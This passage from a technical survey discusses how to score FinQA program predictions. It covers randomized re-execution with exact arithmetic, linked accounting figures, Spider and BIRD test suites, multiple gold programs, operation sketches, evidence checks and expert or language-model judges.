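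$$(s_2p_2-s_1p_1)s_1-(s_2-s_1)s_1p_1=s_1s_2(p_2-p_1)$$

Its degree is 3. If each number can be any of 1,000 positive values, the denominators are never zero and the lemma shows that the programs agree by chance at most 0.3% of the time. The true rate is 0.1%, because the programs agree only when the two prices are equal.

Longer programs need a larger range of values. Each step at most doubles the degree, so the difference between two five-step programs without powers or table operations has degree at most 64. With a million possible values, one test would wrongly accept a different formula at most 0.0064% of the time. The evaluator must calculate with exact fractions, because rounding can make different results look equal.

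The lemma doesn't cover `greater`, which has only two possible results. Suppose the gold program compares $a$ with $b$, the prediction compares $c$ with $b$, and the evaluator draws all three values from the same wide range. The answers agree whenever $b$ is the largest or the smallest, which is two thirds of the time. Repeating the draw ten times would reduce the chance of accepting the wrong program to about 1.7%.

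A formal proof that two programs are equivalent rules out lucky agreement. In *Self-Supervised Learning to Prove Equivalence Between Straight-Line Programs via Rewrite Rules*, Kommrusch, Monperrus and Pouchet (2021) trained a neural network to turn one program into another by applying rules such as $a(b+c)=ab+ac$. Software then checks every step, so the system can't wrongly accept a pair if the rules are sound. It found proofs for 97% of 10,000 equivalent pairs and would have wrongly rejected the other 3%. Random testing with exact arithmetic never rejects equivalent formulas but occasionally accepts different ones. It is also much simpler to build for FinQA's short programs.

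### Figures linked by an accounting identity

Re-execution can wrongly reject a valid derivation if the evaluator changes linked figures separately. In the American Water question, the gold program adds up the year's increases and decreases, while an alternative subtracts the opening balance from the closing one. If the evaluator changes the increases from 53,818 to 60,000 but leaves the balances unchanged, the gold program gives 23,629 and the alternative still gives 17,447.

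This test is unfair because the altered table no longer adds up. If the evaluator also raises the closing balance to 201,419, both programs give 23,629. The evaluator therefore needs a record of which figures depend on others, made either by hand or with software that looks for totals. More random draws won't help, because without that record the two programs are different formulas.

The order of the figures raises a similar problem. Suppose a system identifies the highest and lowest costs by reading the figures, and its program doesn't include a step to find them. The program will pass if the evaluator changes the costs but keeps their order by size, and will soon fail if that order changes. The evaluator has to decide how much of the reasoning the program should contain.

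Re-execution also can't show that the gold program answers the question. If the annotator was wrong to add American Water's interest and penalties, the gold program will still add them when the numbers change.

### Altered tables and database test suites

Pasupat and Liang (2016), in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, used altered tables to remove spurious programs from training data. In one example, the question is where an athlete last finished first, and the answer is Thailand. A program that picks the row with the longest time also returns Thailand, but only by coincidence. Their search found about 25,000 programs per question that gave the right answer.

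The method generated 30 altered tables per question by resampling the cells within each column, keeping sorted columns sorted. It then selected the five tables that best distinguished the programs. Given correct answers for those five, it removed 98.3% of the spurious programs.

Crowd workers' answers were less reliable. In 9% of the 177 questions tested with them, their answers led the method to discard the correct programs. In the remaining questions, the method removed 92.1% of the spurious programs. FinQA wouldn't need crowd workers for this, because the gold program can calculate the answer for each altered report.

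The closest precedent for scoring is Spider, a dataset of 10,181 questions about 200 databases. Each question comes with a gold query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. *Exact-set match* splits the predicted and gold queries into clauses and checks whether the clauses match, regardless of order. Execution accuracy runs both queries on one database and compares the results.

In *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020) added a check that runs the queries on many databases. For each gold query, they created an average of 94 near misses by changing one detail, such as replacing "at least 34" with "more than 34". They then generated 1,000 random databases for each database layout and kept those that exposed near misses the other databases had not.

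They used the resulting test suites to measure how often the older scores were wrong for 21 systems on Spider's 1,034 development questions. Each table cell gives the mean rate of wrong scores across the systems, then the highest rate for any one system.

| Difficulty | Wrongly rejected by exact-set match | Wrongly accepted by execution on one database |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2.2%, 7.2% | 3.6%, 6.0% |
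| Medium | 1.9%, 8.0% | 5.9%, 8.2% |
| Hard | 4.4%, 12.1% | 8.0%, 10.3% |
| Extra hard | 3.2%, 8.2% | 11.0%, 17.6% |
| All | 2.6%, 8.1% | 6.5%, 9.0% |

In Spider, about 70% of the queries that execution accepted and exact-set match rejected were wrong. In FinQA, most of the disputed programs were probably valid, judging by the finance professionals' results. Many database questions ask for a count or a name, and a wrong query can easily return the right one from a small database. A wrong calculation is much less likely to produce the right answer when that answer is a number such as −0.0643, so Spider's 70% shouldn't be applied to FinQA.

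Execution on one database ranked the systems better than exact-set match did, even though its scores were further off on average. Its ranking had a 98% correlation with the test suite's, compared with 91% for exact-set match.

To test the suites, Zhong and colleagues read 100 queries that the suites had accepted but exact-set match had rejected. All 100 were equivalent to their gold queries, so the suites' error rate on such queries is probably below about 3%. They also made the comparison more lenient by putting the gold query's constants into the predictions. This would be inappropriate for FinQA, where choosing the right numbers is much of the task.

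Building the suites took about a week on 16 processors. Running all the gold queries took 75.3 minutes on one processor, compared with 1.2 minutes on the original databases. A single random database per question would have produced the same results for all 21 systems. FinQA's programs are so short that re-executing them would take little computing time. Most of the work would be tracing the arguments to the report and recording which figures are linked.

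Zhong and colleagues also ran into the problem of linked figures. In a database of basketball games, "team A wins" should mean the same as "A's score is higher than B's", but a randomly generated database can contradict this. They recommend that dataset builders specify how to generate realistic data.

### Later evidence from database questions

*Searching for Better Database Queries in the Outputs of Semantic Parsers* (2022) extended the method, with test suites for Spider and four other datasets. However, *Reliable Text-to-SQL in Resource-Constrained Settings with Small LLMs via Iterative Retry Workflows* (2026) evaluates models on Spider with exact-set match and ordinary execution accuracy instead of test suites.

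*CodeS* (2024) explains that BIRD, another database dataset, relies on execution accuracy because its databases hold so many values that lucky matches should be rare. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on ten systems. For each query that passed BIRD's usual test, the software searched for a small database on which that query and the gold query gave different results. Counting queries as wrong when it found such a database lowered the systems' accuracy by 9.8 to 13.5 points.

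Many of the rejected queries were right, so the drop doesn't necessarily contradict the claim about BIRD. Klopfenstein and colleagues read 50 of them from one system and found the prediction at fault in only 26% of cases. Another 10% involved an ambiguous question, and in most of the rest the gold query was wrong. On 36 questions, all ten systems passed the usual test but differed from the gold query, which was at fault in 31 of them.

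One question asks for the date of birth of the youngest patient with an abnormal test result. The gold query should exclude two codes for normal results, but because of a syntax error it excludes only one. It still returns the same date as a correct query on BIRD's own database, so ordinary execution marks the correct query as right, while the more thorough check marks it as wrong.

Re-execution on FinQA could mark a correct program wrong whenever a faulty gold program happens to give the right result. Such disagreements would help find annotation errors, especially when several independent systems agree with each other but not with the gold program. Someone should read them before counting them as the systems' mistakes.

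### Several gold programs for each question

Another way to accept more valid derivations is to collect several gold programs and give credit for matching any of them. Zhong and colleagues suggest this for database questions with more than one acceptable answer, such as a person's name alone or their name and age.

Having three reference programs per question in FinQA's public test set would require writing 2,294 more programs. The benefit depends on how varied the valid programs are. Suppose half of experts use one form and half use another. If the reference is one randomly chosen expert's program, the check rejects half of valid derivations. With two references it rejects a quarter, and with three an eighth. But if only one expert in 50 uses the second form, the extra references will usually repeat the first, and the check will usually still reject the rarer form.

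In Pasupat and Liang's more expressive language, the group of equivalent correct programs had about 3,000 members on average. That is far too many to list, but re-execution handles these variants without a list. Extra gold programs are more useful when a question has several reasonable readings that lead to different formulas. Each new program needs checking, because a wrong one would give credit to every system that makes the same mistake.

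Scores for maths word problems show the same gap. The MWPToolkit evaluator (Lan, 2021) counts an equation as correct only if its tokens are identical to the reference, but accepts a value within 0.0001 of the reference answer.

### Telling the system which formula to use

Instead of accepting more programs, one can tell the system what the gold program looks like. Cho and colleagues do this in TaNOS, a training method that uses *operation sketches*. A sketch gives the formula without the numbers, such as "(operating cash flow − operating cash flow) / operating cash flow", so the model still has to find the numbers for the right years.

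The TaNOS evaluation requires an exact text match for program accuracy. Even so, an eight-billion-parameter model trained with TaNOS scored 83.46% on program accuracy and 85.38% on execution accuracy, a gap of 15 questions out of the 780 FinQA questions that need only the table. A model with ordinary training that also received the sketches scored 69.87% and 73.97%, a gap of 32 questions.

When GPT-5 reworded the sketches, the TaNOS model's scores fell to 75.90% and 78.97%, and the gap grew to 24 questions. This fits the idea that the original sketches helped the model write programs in the annotators' form, although some of the extra disagreements could be wrong programs that gave the right answer by chance.

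The sketches came from the dataset's own annotations, so the scores aren't comparable with those of systems that had to work out the formula. Without a sketch at test time, the TaNOS model's execution accuracy fell to 41.03%. Cho and colleagues argue that users often know roughly which calculation they want. This is plausible for a percentage change, but less so for a question that tests knowledge of a financial term.

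### Checking the evidence with the result

A scorer could require the right result and also require every number in the program to come from the table rows and sentences that FinQA's annotators marked. This would take little extra work, because the marks already exist.

Checking whether a program takes its numbers from the marked table rows would detect a system that subtracts diluted earnings per share when the question asks about basic earnings per share, even if both subtractions give 0.06. But a marked row includes every year's figure, so a program that uses the wrong year from the right row would pass. To catch that error, the check would need marks on individual cells.

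An evidence check would also reject some valid derivations. If the annotator marked American Water's increases and decreases, a program that uses the opening and closing balances would fail. The non-vested shares program would pass because its share counts come from relevant evidence, unless the scorer also required it to use the price. The check is better for flagging programs to read than for deciding whether they are correct. Measuring its error rate on FinQA would require a sample of programs that experts had judged separately.

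### Expert and model judges

A person with financial training can accept a derivation from other rows, recognise an unchanged price and notice a faulty gold program. The main drawback is the time this takes. At an assumed five minutes per program, reading all 676 answers from a system in the Vietnamese competition would take one expert about 56 hours. Reading only Innovation-LLM's 63 disputed answers in the smaller-model track would take just over five hours.

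A language model would be a cheaper check. *FuncEvalGMN* (2024) used GPT-4 as a second check on pairs of SQL queries because execution had accepted too many wrong ones. On financial questions, *Fin-R1* and *DianJin-R1* (both 2025) used language models as judges, but mostly to select training examples or compare final answers. *Architecture Matters More Than Scale* (2026) scored 492 FinQA validation questions by exact and approximate numerical match, and added a secondary measure intended to capture correct reasoning.

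A judge that is shown the gold program may reject any program that looks different from it, while a judge that isn't may accept a fluent explanation that uses the wrong row. Comparing a judge's verdicts with experts' verdicts on the same programs would give separate rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection.

Using the judge only on disputed programs limits how much its mistakes can change the score. If it is wrong about 10% of those programs, the final score moves by at most 0.24 points for FinQANet and 0.93 points for Innovation-LLM. If it judges every answer with the same error rate, the score could be off by as much as 10 points, which is more than the gap it was meant to explain.
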